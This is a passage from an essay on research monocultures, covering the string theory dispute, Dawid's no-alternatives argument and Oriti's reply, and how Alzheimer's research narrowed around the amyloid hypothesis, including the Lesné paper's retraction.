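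The string theorist Joseph Polchinski, who reviewed both books, went further. According to josh1, in *Top string theorist gives brief but educational review of smolin and woit*, he credited string theory with predicting dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. He cited Steven Weinberg, who had argued in 1987 that if many universes exist with different amounts of energy in empty space, observers should expect to find a small amount in theirs. String theory can supply the many universes, but Weinberg's argument would work with any theory that did.

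Smolin's main technical objection concerns background independence. In Einstein's theory of gravity, matter changes the shape of space and time, so events don't happen against a fixed background. String theorists usually begin their calculations with a fixed background, and Smolin argues that a fundamental theory must do without one. According to a participant's paraphrase in Science Forums' *Polchinski's review of Woit and Smolin*, Polchinski replies that background independence is a property of how a theory is written down, not of the theory itself. Smolin concedes that Maldacena's proposal, if true in its strongest form, would make string theory partly background independent. They disagree about whether physicists should expect to find a better formulation of string theory or should start from theories that are already background independent.

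Smolin also complains that string theorists rely on unproved conjectures, including Maldacena's. Duff says that physicists often adopt a well-supported conjecture as a working hypothesis while they look for a proof. Smolin, who does not claim that the conjectures are false, worries that people who take them for granted will stop trying to prove them. Duff does not address this worry.

The complaint most relevant to research monocultures is that string theorists' numbers and habits narrowed the field. Woit's review *The Trouble With Physics* quotes Smolin's view that string theorists are more open-minded individually than as a group. Smolin argues that the narrowness hurt string theory itself, since membranes, eleven dimensions and the landscape were all neglected for long periods before they became central. Gilbert and Loveridge quote Polchinski calling the concentration on strings "a scientific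 judgement, made by a very diverse group of theorists". Duff concedes part of Smolin's case. He says he has criticised "superstring orthodoxy" himself and that string theorists face pressure to conform, especially in the United States, though no more than people in other subjects.

Duff uses hiring figures to answer a cruder version of the complaint, a newspaper's claim that only three of the hundreds of research appointments in American universities since 1990 had gone to people outside string theory. He says that in his own department, at Imperial College, seven of the twelve appointments since 1990 went to people outside the field. That refutes any suggestion of a near-total monopoly, but string theorists still received 42 per cent of the appointments. Duff also says that talented young physicists "are voting with their feet" for string theory. Smolin answers that their choices are poor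 evidence of the theory's merit when one choice brings much better career prospects than another.

Smolin proposes spreading the risk as an investor would, with funds for new ideas and posts for independent thinkers. A press review that the physicist Steve Hsu posted on his blog, infoproc (2006), quotes Smolin as saying that this would involve "perhaps two dozen theorists". That is a small share of the profession, but about as many particle theorists as were hired in an average year at the time.

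It is hard to know whom to fund. Jagannathan (2006), a physicist with no stake in string theory, remarks in *Not Even Wrong*, a joint review of the two books, that Smolin seems to suggest he would know whom to pick. Duff cites Garrett Lisi, a physicist without a university post whose unified theory Smolin praised publicly. Jacques Distler and Skip Garibaldi then proved that the theory had room for only one family of matter particles, of the wrong kind, whereas nature has three. The case shows why physicists who think they can already recognise the best approach see little reason to fund the others. But one misjudged case does not show that a committee would choose badly, and an investor who spreads risk expects most bets to fail.

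Jagannathan also thought that Woit damaged a possibly sound case with intemperate language and digressions, and he was unconvinced by Smolin's history, in which every generation before Smolin's own made a fundamental discovery. Duff says that the best way for critics to win is to produce a better alternative, and that nobody has done so. His argument is close to an inference that the philosopher Richard Dawid defends and the quantum gravity theorist Daniele Oriti disputes.

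### Variety inside the dominant approach

Gilbert and Loveridge tried to explain why string theory did so much better than loop quantum gravity. String theorists outnumber loop researchers by about ten to one worldwide, which gives an effective number of approaches of 1.2, counting only these two. Gilbert and Loveridge interviewed about 50 people in five countries, from new graduate students to retired professors, for an average of 90 minutes each. They coded 32 of the interviews for expressions of taste, recording whether the person preferred ideas from particle physics or from Einstein's theory of gravity, useful results or deep truths, and working with others or alone.

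Loop researchers almost all preferred Einstein's theory, and tended to be what Gilbert and Loveridge call "visionary". String theorists were mostly "pragmatic", but their tastes in physics covered the whole range, and which kind of physics they preferred had little to do with their status. One interviewee with a background in relativity treated string theory as a theory of gravity when most colleagues saw it as a theory of particles, and this led to work on black holes that proved important in the 1990s. Gilbert and Loveridge suggest that string theory became dominant partly because string theorists tolerated more disagreement of this kind, and also had more money and prestige.

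This seems to contradict Smolin's picture of a narrow community, but both may be right, because string theorists could welcome many ways of thinking about strings while paying little attention to people who did not work on strings. Variety may also be a result of dominance as well as a cause, since a community ten times as large, with more jobs to offer, will attract a wider range of people. Interviews conducted decades after 1984 cannot establish which came first, and 32 people are too few to represent two worldwide communities with much precision.

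### What the programme produced

String theory has produced useful results even though nobody has tested it as a theory of nature. String theorists derived the entropy of black holes, which explained a formula that Hawking had reached by other means. Physicists have used Maldacena's proposal to study superconductors, fluids and the hot soup of quarks that forms when heavy nuclei collide. Duff reports that Maldacena's paper had more than 7,000 citations by 2011. Particle theorists also use the mathematics of strings to shorten ordinary calculations. In pure mathematics, Witten won a Fields Medal in 1990, and the mathematician Michael Atiyah credited physical theories with opening up new areas of the subject.

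Smolin accepts all this but denies that useful by-products are evidence for or against the theory. Duff instead argues that the work was worth doing even if the theory fails, and that none of these results would exist if the critics had stopped it. Smolin never asked for the work to be stopped, and the results don't show what the same people would have found if more of them had worked on something else. Still, a dominant approach can be worth pursuing for reasons unrelated to its original promise, and any assessment of a monoculture has to weigh its harms against its useful by-products.

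### Opinion and employment in the 2020s

Physicists in general are much less committed to string theory than its share of quantum gravity researchers suggests. For the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) surveyed participants at a black hole conference in August 2024, and 85 of the 151 registered participants replied. When asked for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, 21 per cent chose string theory, more than twice the share of any rival, but 51 per cent chose "other" or had no opinion. String theory received 16 of the 31 votes for a named quantum theory, a bare majority, although Chen and colleagues say that those with a preference "overwhelmingly" favoured it.

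A larger poll gave a similar result. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 responses to an online questionnaire that the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* ran in summer 2025. String theory came first among the named theories with 18.9 per cent, while 28.7 per cent had no opinion. Another 17.7 per cent thought that gravity is not quantum, and 12.7 per cent chose loop quantum gravity. String theory therefore led loop quantum gravity by about three to two among these respondents, compared with ten to one among researchers.

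Respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not represent all physicists. Many respondents do not work on gravity, and the specialists may know better or may just have more invested in the answer. The surveys asked which theory is the best candidate. A physicist could pick string theory and still think too many people work on it, or reject it and still value its methods.

Reports from 2026 disagree about the field's health. Wolchover writes that string theory is still the most popular candidate for a theory of everything. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, writes that good students no longer enter fundamental theory, physics departments do not hire in it and funding agencies do not pay for it. He adds that most researchers who still have jobs have quietly dropped the best-known ideas. In a comment on the same post, Amitabh Lath, who works on one of the LHC's main experiments, suggests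 that the failure to find supersymmetric particles reduced enthusiasm for string theory, and he thinks that science "worked the way its supposed to". Woit is a committed critic and gives no numbers, and Poppitz's count ends in 2017, so it is hard to tell whether string theory is shrinking faster than the rest of particle theory.

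## The argument that a theory is probably right because no rival has been found

When Duff tells string theory's critics to produce something better, he treats the lack of a rival as a point in the theory's favour. The philosopher Richard Dawid developed this idea into a general account of how scientists can reasonably trust a theory before anyone has tested it. His book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) uses string theory as its main case. He now calls the method "meta-empirical assessment", because it relies on observations about the research process rather than about the things the theory describes.

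Dawid says in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that an untested theory can become fairly probable because no rival has been found, though it cannot be as well established as one that experiments have confirmed. If he is right, the lack of serious rivals that critics of a research monoculture complain about can also be evidence that the dominant theory is correct.

### Dawid's three grounds for trust

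According to the no-alternatives argument, a theory is probably right if a serious search has found no rival. Dawid thinks scientists rely on this argument even for well-tested theories. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has passed many tests, but a different theory could fit all the old data and predict a different result for the next experiment. Physicists trust general relativity's next prediction partly because they have searched for such a theory without finding one.

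Dawid's argument from unexpected explanation applies when a theory built to explain one thing turns out to explain another. String theorists' derivation of black hole entropy is a possible example.

The meta-inductive argument is that a new theory deserves more trust if earlier theories from the same research tradition had the same kind of support and later passed their tests. In *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Dawid of Stockholm University gives the example of the Higgs boson. Physicists were confident that it existed long before experimenters found it in 2012, because they had no other satisfactory way to explain the masses of elementary particles.

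According to Dawid, all three arguments give information about how many other theories could do the job. If there were many, scientists would probably have found some of them, and would have needed a lot of luck to choose the theories that later succeeded. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) explains that the method requires at least two of the three arguments together.

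### The premises of the no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, put the argument in Bayesian form, in which evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable. Let T be the claim that the theory is right, in the limited sense that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have found no alternative that meets the same theoretical requirements, explains the same data and predicts the results of the same future experiments. The aim is to show that

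P(T | F) > P(T)

T and F have no direct connection, since string theory predicts nothing about what physicists will fail to invent. Dawid and colleagues connect them through the number of suitable alternatives that exist, including those nobody has thought of. They need five premises:

1. If one already knew the number of alternatives, learning that nobody had found one would not change one's confidence in the theory.
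2. The difficulty of the search, which depends on the problem and on scientists' skill and resources, is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is right.
5. At least two different numbers of alternatives are possible, and the smaller one makes both a failed search and a correct theory more likely than the larger one does.

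The inequality follows because having fewer alternatives makes both F and T more likely, or at worst leaves the probability of one of them unchanged. F is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, which is in turn evidence that the theory is right. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, unless one is certain that there are.

Premise 2 is open to doubt, since a problem might be hard because few theories can solve it. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general version of the theorem for cases where a problem's difficulty and the number of theories that can solve it are not independent. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that their proof begs the question, because it cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept this kind of evidence.

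The argument also depends on what counts as a separate theory, just as the effective number of approaches depends on how they are categorized. Dawid and colleagues count theories as one if they make identical predictions or differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. Particle physicists, for example, believed that nothing could replace the Higgs mechanism, but did not particularly trust any one version of it. The argument therefore tends to support a broad framework more than any specific theory within it.

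### How much the argument adds

The theorem shows that F raises the probability of T, but not by how much. The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real field. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a probability of 0.3 before learning whether anyone has found a rival. By Bayes's rule, its probability after a failed search is

P(T | F) = P(T) × P(F | T) / [P(T) × P(F | T) + P(not T) × P(F | not T)]

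Suppose a theory has a 0.3 probability of being right before anyone looks for rivals. If many capable people then spend years on other ideas, the probability of finding no rival might be 0.8 if the theory is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Finding none would raise the theory's probability to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If hardly anyone looks, those probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.85, and finding no rival would raise the theory's probability only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.595), or 0.32.

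Physicists in both cases can truthfully say that nobody has found a rival. After the wide search, that fact more than doubles the theory's probability, because it was four times as likely if the theory was right as if it was wrong. After the thin search it was only about 1.1 times as likely, so the probability hardly changes. The lack of rivals is therefore weaker evidence in a field that pays nobody to look for them. When the leading approach attracts nearly all the grants and students, rivals will be scarce whether or not that approach is right.

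Supporters of the leading theory can therefore gain from a wide search, but they also take a risk. With these numbers, a wide search has a 62 per cent chance of finding a rival, which would reduce the theory's probability to about 0.10. A thin search has only a 12 per cent chance of finding one.

Outsiders often can't tell how thorough a search was. Suppose the physicist thinks the search was equally likely to have been wide or thin. Learning that it found no rival raises the probability that the theory is right from 0.3 to 0.42, and the probability that the search was thin from 0.5 to 0.70. Both rise by a factor of about 1.4, so finding no rival supports the conclusion that the search was thin as much as it supports the theory.

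Dawid and colleagues recognise this problem. They say that a failed search for rivals could be stronger evidence that the question is too hard for current science than that the theory is right. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid similarly says that scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough to find the alternatives. He concludes that none of his three arguments gives significant support alone, but that the no-alternatives and meta-inductive arguments can together.

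### Whether a failed search can count for much

In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), the philosopher Tushar Menon argues that Dawid has to show that the argument gives a theory more than negligible support, and has not. Menon claims that the argument is significant only if one chooses implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives.

A second illustration shows why the starting probabilities matter. Suppose that a theory with 10 equally good alternatives has one chance in 11 of being right, and that a search has one chance in 10 of finding any particular alternative. An optimist thinks it equally likely that there are no alternatives or 10. After a failed search, the optimist's probability for the theory rises from 55 to 76 per cent. A pessimist thinks it equally likely that there are 10 or 100. The same failed search convinces the pessimist that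 there are 10, but raises the theory's probability only from 5 to 9 per cent. The argument is strong only for people who already think there may be very few alternatives.

Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities his argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. The no-alternatives argument then depends on the meta-inductive one, because the field's past successes have to be the evidence that theories usually have few alternatives.

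A list of successes like the Higgs boson means little unless one also knows how many theories had the same support and failed. Nowry (2024), in a master's thesis at York University in Canada, argues that Dawid's arguments would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether equally well. Physicists later refuted that theory, which held that light travels through a medium. Nowry adds that the LHC's failure to find supersymmetric particles makes the meta-inductive argument less trustworthy. The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws the opposite conclusion from history to Dawid. He argues that scientists could repeatedly think of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence, and that later researchers then found very different ones that fit it equally well.

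### Oriti's principle of proliferation

Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, accepts that quantum gravity theorists like himself must judge theories without experiments, because they have to decide what to work on. But he argues that this makes it more important to develop rival theories. His "principle of proliferation" is to construct as many alternatives as possible to the dominant theory and to test all the theories against one another. He says that tolerating rivals is not enough, because someone has to develop them until they could replace the dominant theory.

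Oriti gives several reasons why rival theories improve testing. A rival can suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of. It can also draw attention to a small discrepancy that is central to the rival but that supporters of the leading theory would dismiss. Comparing the two theories clarifies what the leading one claims. These ideas go back to John Stuart Mill and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, but Oriti thinks they matter most when experiments are scarce, because physicists then have little else to correct their biases.

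He also disputes the premise of the no-alternatives argument. He thinks scientists never have only one idea for explaining something. When they say there is no alternative, they usually mean that no other theory is as well developed or meets all their requirements. Both standards can be unfair. Duff, for instance, expects a final theory to explain all the forces, but Oriti does not think a theory of quantum gravity has to do so. A small programme will also look underdeveloped beside a large one, even if it has made more progress relative to its funding and staff.

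Oriti therefore argues that scientists reach the conclusion "there is no alternative" by applying other standards, and that they should examine those standards. Treating the conclusion as further evidence only strengthens an existing consensus. His example is a new phenomenon for which someone has just proposed the first explanation. The explanation has no rivals yet, but that is almost no evidence that it is right.

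Dawid can answer this example, since his formula gives almost no weight to a failure to find rivals when the search has hardly begun. He and Oriti agree that the argument needs a wide search, but disagree about what to do when that search fails. Dawid would trust the theory more, whereas Oriti thinks scientists should develop more rivals. Oriti's stronger objection is that the leading theory's supporters may decide which rivals count, in which case having many researchers does not guarantee a wide search.

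Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, warns that depending too heavily on such arguments makes science less reliable, and uses string theory as his example. He helped found loop quantum gravity, so he has a stake in the dispute, as string theorists do.

### What rivals cost

A serious objection to proliferation is that working theories are hard to build, as Oriti himself stresses. A rival theory of quantum gravity could occupy dozens of people for their whole careers, and some of them might otherwise have helped to make the leading theory testable. Aiming for "as many as possible" also leaves it unclear when to stop. Oriti is reluctant to abandon even theories that the evidence has counted against, because they sometimes recover. But geologists were right to stop developing theories with fixed continents once they had the magnetic evidence, and paying people to continue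 would have taken money from better work.

Oriti suggests setting priorities by favouring work that brings a theory closer to an experiment, and by counting it against a theory if many attempts have failed to connect it to observations. He also accepts that individual scientists may stick with a theory they find convincing, as long as the community keeps producing others.

The Bayesian illustration also suggests that developing rivals is most valuable when people believe the leading theory mainly because it has none, as with string theory, and much less valuable when experiments already support the theory, as with plate tectonics. The benefit also shrinks as the search widens. In the first illustration, moving from a thin search to a wide one raises the theory's probability after a failed search from 0.32 to 0.63. A still better search, eight times as likely to fail if the theory was right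 as if it was wrong, would raise it only to 0.77.

A rival theory can be useful even if it fails. Lisi worked out his theory in enough detail for Distler and Garibaldi to show what was wrong with it, which widened the search for alternatives slightly. A proposal that nobody develops adds almost nothing to that search.

### Dawid's restatement and the claim of uniqueness

Dawid says in his recent restatement that string theorists in the 1990s were confident their theory was correct and expected major progress soon. Progress then slowed, he says, and in public they now tend to say that the theory is worth pursuing, not that it is likely to be right. Dawid thinks the arguments for its viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. But another 25 years without a rival strengthen the no-alternatives argument only to the extent that people were developing rivals during that time, and far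 fewer people did that than worked on string theory.

Some theorists have tried to show that string theory is the only theory that satisfies certain assumptions. Such a proof would be stronger than a failed search, because it would also rule out theories that nobody has thought of, but only if the assumptions were true. In his blog post *This Week's Hype*, a response to Wolchover's 2026 article, Woit discusses a paper in which Cheung and colleagues claim to derive string theory from the fewest assumptions possible.

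Two of these assumptions concern amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the chances of different outcomes when particles collide. Woit says neither assumption matches anything physicists have observed or found in successful theories, and that Cheung and colleagues chose them because string theory has these properties. He had only looked at the paper quickly, and a string theorist might have independent reasons for the assumptions. Without such reasons, the proof would exclude rivals by definition, which is one of the practices Oriti criticises.

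## How Alzheimer's research narrowed to amyloid

Alzheimer's researchers can test their theories on patients, a check that string theorists lack, but most of the field still backed one theory for decades. Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia. In 1907 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described plaques and tangles in the brain of a woman who had died in her fifties. Plaques are clumps between nerve cells, made mostly of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. Tangles are twisted fibres inside the cells, made mostly of a protein called tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of amyloid-beta starts the disease and the rest follows from it.

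### The amyloid cascade

The geneticist John Hardy, then in London, and his colleague Gerald Higgins named the "amyloid cascade hypothesis" in a two-page article, *Alzheimer's disease* (1992). In Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer’s?* (2022), Hardy recalls typing it over a long weekend, with no idea how popular it would become. Other papers have since cited it more than 10,000 times. The cascade has four steps:

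1. Enzymes cut up a larger protein, the amyloid precursor protein (APP), and release amyloid-beta.
2. Amyloid-beta accumulates and forms plaques.
3. The accumulation changes tau, which forms tangles inside nerve cells.
4. The cells die, and dementia follows.

In *Amyloid deposition as the central event in the aetiology of Alzheimer's disease*, Hardy and Allsop had already proposed this order and argued that it probably holds in all cases, whatever the trigger. About ten years later, Hardy and Selkoe attributed the accumulation to an imbalance between how much amyloid-beta the brain makes and how much it clears. If this order is right, a drug that removes amyloid early enough should prevent the later steps, while a drug aimed at tangles would act only partway through the process.

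### The genetic evidence

People inherit their genes long before they fall ill, so a gene linked to Alzheimer's cannot be a result of the disease. This makes genetics unusually good evidence about causes.

People with Down's syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21. In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong found that the plaques in their brains contain the same protein, amyloid, as the plaques in Alzheimer's patients. In her autobiographical essay *Rachael Neve* (2022), Neve recalls that by then scientists knew that almost everyone with Down's syndrome who reached 50 developed Alzheimer's. In 1987 her laboratory and three others simultaneously cloned the gene for the amyloid precursor protein (APP), which turned out to be on chromosome 21. A third copy of the gene would explain the extra amyloid.

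Carol Jennings, a Nottingham schoolteacher, wrote to Hardy's group in 1986 because her father and several of her aunts and uncles had developed Alzheimer's in their mid-fifties. In 1990 Hardy's colleague Marie-Christine Chartier-Harlin found that the affected relatives had a mutation in the APP gene that made them produce too much amyloid. Researchers later found that mutations in two other genes, presenilin 1 and presenilin 2, also cause early Alzheimer's. Both genes code for part of an enzyme that cuts amyloid-beta out of the APP protein, and the mutations make amyloid accumulate. No other gene is known to cause the disease directly, although many raise the risk.

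In 2012 researchers at the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics reported that a rare variant of the APP gene lowered amyloid-beta production by about 40 per cent in cultured cells, and that elderly carriers were much less likely to have Alzheimer's. This evidence is especially useful because it concerns the common, late-onset form of the disease.

Together these findings are strong evidence that faults in how the brain handles APP can start Alzheimer's, but weaker evidence that plaques do the damage. Enzymes cut APP twice to make amyloid-beta, and the first cut leaves a longer fragment called C99. In 1989 Neve and Bruce Yankner reported that C99 killed nerve cells in culture but amyloid-beta did not. The Icelandic variant hinders the first cut, so it should reduce both fragments and cannot show which one is harmful. Ralph Nixon, a neuroscientist in New York, reported in 2010 that presenilin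 1 mutations also disrupt lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. The geneticist Rudy Tanzi told Quanta Magazine that anyone who looks at the three genes and denies that amyloid is a cause is ignoring the evidence or "being disingenuous". Neve and Nixon accept that the genes cause the disease but disagree with him about how.

It is also unclear how closely the rare families resemble other people with Alzheimer's. Mutations in the three genes cause less than 1 per cent of cases, and Quanta Magazine reports that only around 600 families worldwide have the Jennings family's form. Scientific American's *Alzheimer's, Inc*, an opinion article by critics of the hypothesis, says that up to 40 per cent of people in their seventies have amyloid deposits but normal cognition. Defenders can reply that amyloid appears decades before symptoms, so many of these people may not have fallen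 ill yet. Plaques are also relatively scarce in the brain regions where the damage starts.

### How the narrowing worked

Before researchers agreed on amyloid, they had agreed that Alzheimer's and senility were one disease. Doctors had long regarded Alzheimer's as a rare disease of middle age and senility as part of growing old. According to APM Reports (2019), a few neurologists and leaders of the new US National Institute on Aging (NIA) argued in the 1970s that the two were the same, and told Congress that they would soon find a cure if they had enough money. Combining the two brought attention to millions of neglected patients. It also let researchers treat the genes of a few hundred families as evidence about all of those patients.

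The amyloid hypothesis then gave drug companies a molecule to remove and a gene to study. Rival ideas, such as inflammation, infection or faults in the way cells handle cholesterol, were vaguer, partly because fewer people had worked on them. Hardy describes "a kind of Darwinian competition of ideas", which amyloid won. Amyloid was a reasonable bet for a company choosing a drug target in the mid-1990s.

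The standard laboratory animal made the amyloid hypothesis harder to reconsider. In the mid-1990s the company Athena Neurosciences bred mice with a mutated human APP gene. Their brains filled with plaques and their memories failed, and removing the amyloid partly restored their memories. Because an amyloid gene had made the mice ill, tests on them favoured amyloid drugs and were of little use for assessing a drug against, say, a virus that the mice did not have. *Alzheimer’s disease drug-development pipeline*, a study of clinical trials, describes a "translational gap" between the many successes in animals and the lack of any in patients.

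The best-known account of how rival ideas fared is the journalist Sharon Begley's investigation *The Maddening Saga of How an Alzheimer's 'Cabal' Thwarted Progress toward a Cure for Decades*, which the health news site STAT published in June 2019. She drew on more than two dozen interviews with scientists whose ideas lay outside the amyloid hypothesis.

One of them was Ruth Itzhaki, a neurobiologist in Manchester who had found herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients in 1991. In 2004 she applied for an Alzheimer's Association fellowship intended for unconventional research. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but another gave her 3 out of 10 on important criteria and a third called the subject "a fringe topic". The Association turned her down. Neve saw similar disagreements as a reviewer for the Association, which asked each pair of reviewers to agree on a score. She would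 give a proposal outside the amyloid hypothesis a 9, and a reviewer who favoured amyloid would give it a 1.

When money is scarce, one hostile review can stop an application from being funded, so supporters of the leading approach can block rival proposals without a majority on the panel. If a quarter of all reviewers would mark down any proposal that ignores amyloid, and each proposal goes to four reviewers chosen at random, only 32 per cent of such proposals will avoid a hostile reviewer.

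Journals and conferences added to the narrowing. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected Itzhaki's 1991 finding before a less prominent one accepted it. In 2010 a reviewer of one of her grant proposals criticised her for having few papers in leading journals. She told Begley that she applied every year to speak at the field's main conference and got one ten-minute slot, in 2004, after a colleague lobbied the organisers. In other years she could only display a poster.

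Senior scientists also discouraged younger researchers. When Malú Tansey gave her first university talk as a junior professor, in 2002, a senior colleague stood up and said that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She moved most of her work to Parkinson's disease. Kyle Travaglini wrote his thesis on the lung after two Stanford professors advised him in 2015, when he was a new graduate student, against working on Alzheimer's. They said amyloid drugs would solve it within two or three years.

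Companies took their advice from the same leading academics. Daniel Alkon, a former government neuroscientist, offered drug companies a compound meant to restore the connections between nerve cells, and found that they were interested only in whether it removed amyloid. One reason, a drug industry scientist told Begley, was that an executive whose amyloid drug failed could say the best academics had recommended it, while one who had tried something else had no such excuse.

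### What the testimony can establish

Begley's sources and Neve are mostly people who lost out, and scientists in every field blame reviewers for rejections. Since NIH turns down most applicants, many of these proposals would have failed anyway. Begley herself writes that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor nefarious, and that its members believed in their theory.

Some of the evidence goes beyond personal complaints. Itzhaki, for example, showed Begley the written reviews. Nikolaos Robakis said he lost grants because he left amyloid out of his proposals, but he had NIH funding throughout. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading advocate of the hypothesis, denied that anyone had deliberately tried to block other approaches. He said he had "no doubt" that broader research would have brought more progress, but blamed small budgets. Another advocate, Paul Aisen, defended the choices as support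 for the most promising studies and rejected the idea that more openness would have helped.

Neve's two accounts show that it can be hard to tell whether an official is enforcing the dominant view or helping a dissenter. In Begley's article, an NIH official tells Neve to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her grants. In her own essay, her programme officer recommends a "pro-amyloid collaborator", but after three years he renews her grant even though its score is too low to qualify. He may have recommended the collaborator because he knew what the panel wanted. Neve says that private donors kept her laboratory open in the late 1990s.

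The narrowing probably delayed tests of the excluded ideas, but that doesn't show the ideas were right. Alkon's compound had unimpressive results in a small trial. Researchers at Columbia University tested an antiviral drug in Alzheimer's patients and reported in 2025 that it had not slowed the disease.

### Amyloid's share of trials, drugs and grants

Raymond Tesi, one of Begley's sources, estimated that the amyloid approach accounted for 90 per cent of spending on Alzheimer's research and drug development in 2015. Tesi runs a company with a rival approach, and amyloid's share is far lower in published counts of trials and drugs.

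*Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* found that 145 of the 221 trials of disease-modifying drugs registered from 2002 to 2012, or 65.6 per cent, targeted amyloid. Disease-modifying drugs are meant to slow or stop the disease, not just ease its symptoms. Critics often quote this percentage, and Quanta Magazine gives it without limiting it to disease-modifying drugs. *BACE-1 and γ-Secretase as Therapeutic Targets for Alzheimer's Disease* puts the total number of Alzheimer's trials in the same period at 413, so about 35 per cent of all trials targeted amyloid.

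Since 2016, Jeffrey Cummings of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) and his colleagues have published a yearly count of the drugs in registered trials. *Tau and neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* reports their 2022 figures. The newest count is dated 1 January 2026. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) reports it as 158 drugs in 192 trials and puts amyloid's share at about 20 per cent, which UNLV (2026) gives more exactly as 18 per cent. The table's figures of 35, 14 and 25 are calculated from the published counts.

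| Date | What the count covers | Amyloid's share of all (per cent) | Share of disease-modifying only (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | Trials | 35 | 66 |
| 2016 | Drugs | 33 | not given |
| 2022 | Drugs | 14 | 17 |
| 2024 | Drugs | 18 | not given |
| 2026 | Drugs | 18 | about 25 |

Amyloid's share of the drugs has almost halved since 2016, despite a slight rise since 2022. The number of amyloid drugs also fell, from just under 40 to about 28. Over the same decade, drugs aimed at tau and at inflammation each rose from 6 per cent of the total to nearly 20. These counts give a small early trial the same weight as a large late one, so they may understate amyloid's share of the money. They also leave out gene therapies, supplements and lifestyle changes.

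*The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a 2026 opinion article, sorts 497 mid-stage and late-stage trials since 2010 by target. Of these, 153 (31 per cent) targeted amyloid. The article describes the field as "less mechanistically monolithic than its critics often suggest". The effective number of approaches is 5.0 if the 118 unclassified trials count as one approach, and 6.9 if each counts separately. But many of the non-amyloid trials tested drugs to treat symptoms or to protect nerve cells generally. Among trials aimed at a specific suspected cause, such as amyloid, tau, inflammation, metabolism or blood vessels, 62 per cent targeted amyloid and the effective number of approaches is 2.4.

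The figures for US federal grants depend even more on definitions. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, claimed that for 20 years Alzheimer's research had gone to one hypothesis and that officials had shut down all others. The Alzheimer's Association's *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths* reports that less than 14 per cent of new NIH Alzheimer's projects from 2014 to 2023 focused on amyloid as a target for treatment. This is good evidence against Kennedy's claim for those years, but the figure counts projects rather than dollars and presumably excludes studies of how amyloid forms or how to detect it.

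At the other extreme, the journalist Charles Piller reported in Science in 2022 that projects mentioning amyloid received about $1.6 billion that year, roughly half of NIH's Alzheimer's spending. That count is too broad, because researchers testing rival theories usually mention amyloid too. Amyloid's real share in recent years probably lies between the two figures. Neither figure covers the 1990s and early 2000s, when many of Begley's sources say they were shut out. NIH's Alzheimer's budget was also much smaller then. It grew from $425 million in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2019, which left far more money for other ideas.

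The NIA, which leads this research within NIH, does not seem to have published a figure for amyloid's share. Its director's *Alzheimer’s and Related Dementias Research Update* (Hodes 2024) presents amyloid as one of several areas of research and stresses the growth in funding. NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya, has criticised past funding as too narrow. Yet according to Being Patient's *NIH Alzheimer’s Research Funding Is Back — for 49% Fewer Projects*, grants for work on other causes fell from 158 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. The total number of projects also fell by about half, so work on other causes kept roughly the same share of projects.

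### The Lesné paper

None of this narrowing required anyone to cheat, but in 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota published a paper in Nature that has since become the centre of a fraud scandal. They reported that a particular small cluster of amyloid-beta, taken from the brains of mice, impaired memory in rats. The result was attractive because the amount of plaque in a patient's brain is a poor guide to the severity of the dementia. The amyloid hypothesis could survive this objection if small clusters, known as oligomers, did the damage.

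In *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, an extract from his 2025 book *Doctored*, Piller recalls that a whistleblower contacted him in December 2021. In July 2022 he reported in *Science* on evidence that someone had manipulated images in the 2006 paper. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of every author except Lesné, who later resigned from the university.

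The headline above the extract, that research supporting the amyloid hypothesis was fraudulent, is a large exaggeration. The genetic case for the hypothesis is just as strong without Lesné's 2006 paper. The Down's syndrome findings, the APP and presenilin mutations, Hardy and Higgins's article, the Athena mice and the first amyloid vaccine all came before it, and the Icelandic variant was a separate discovery.

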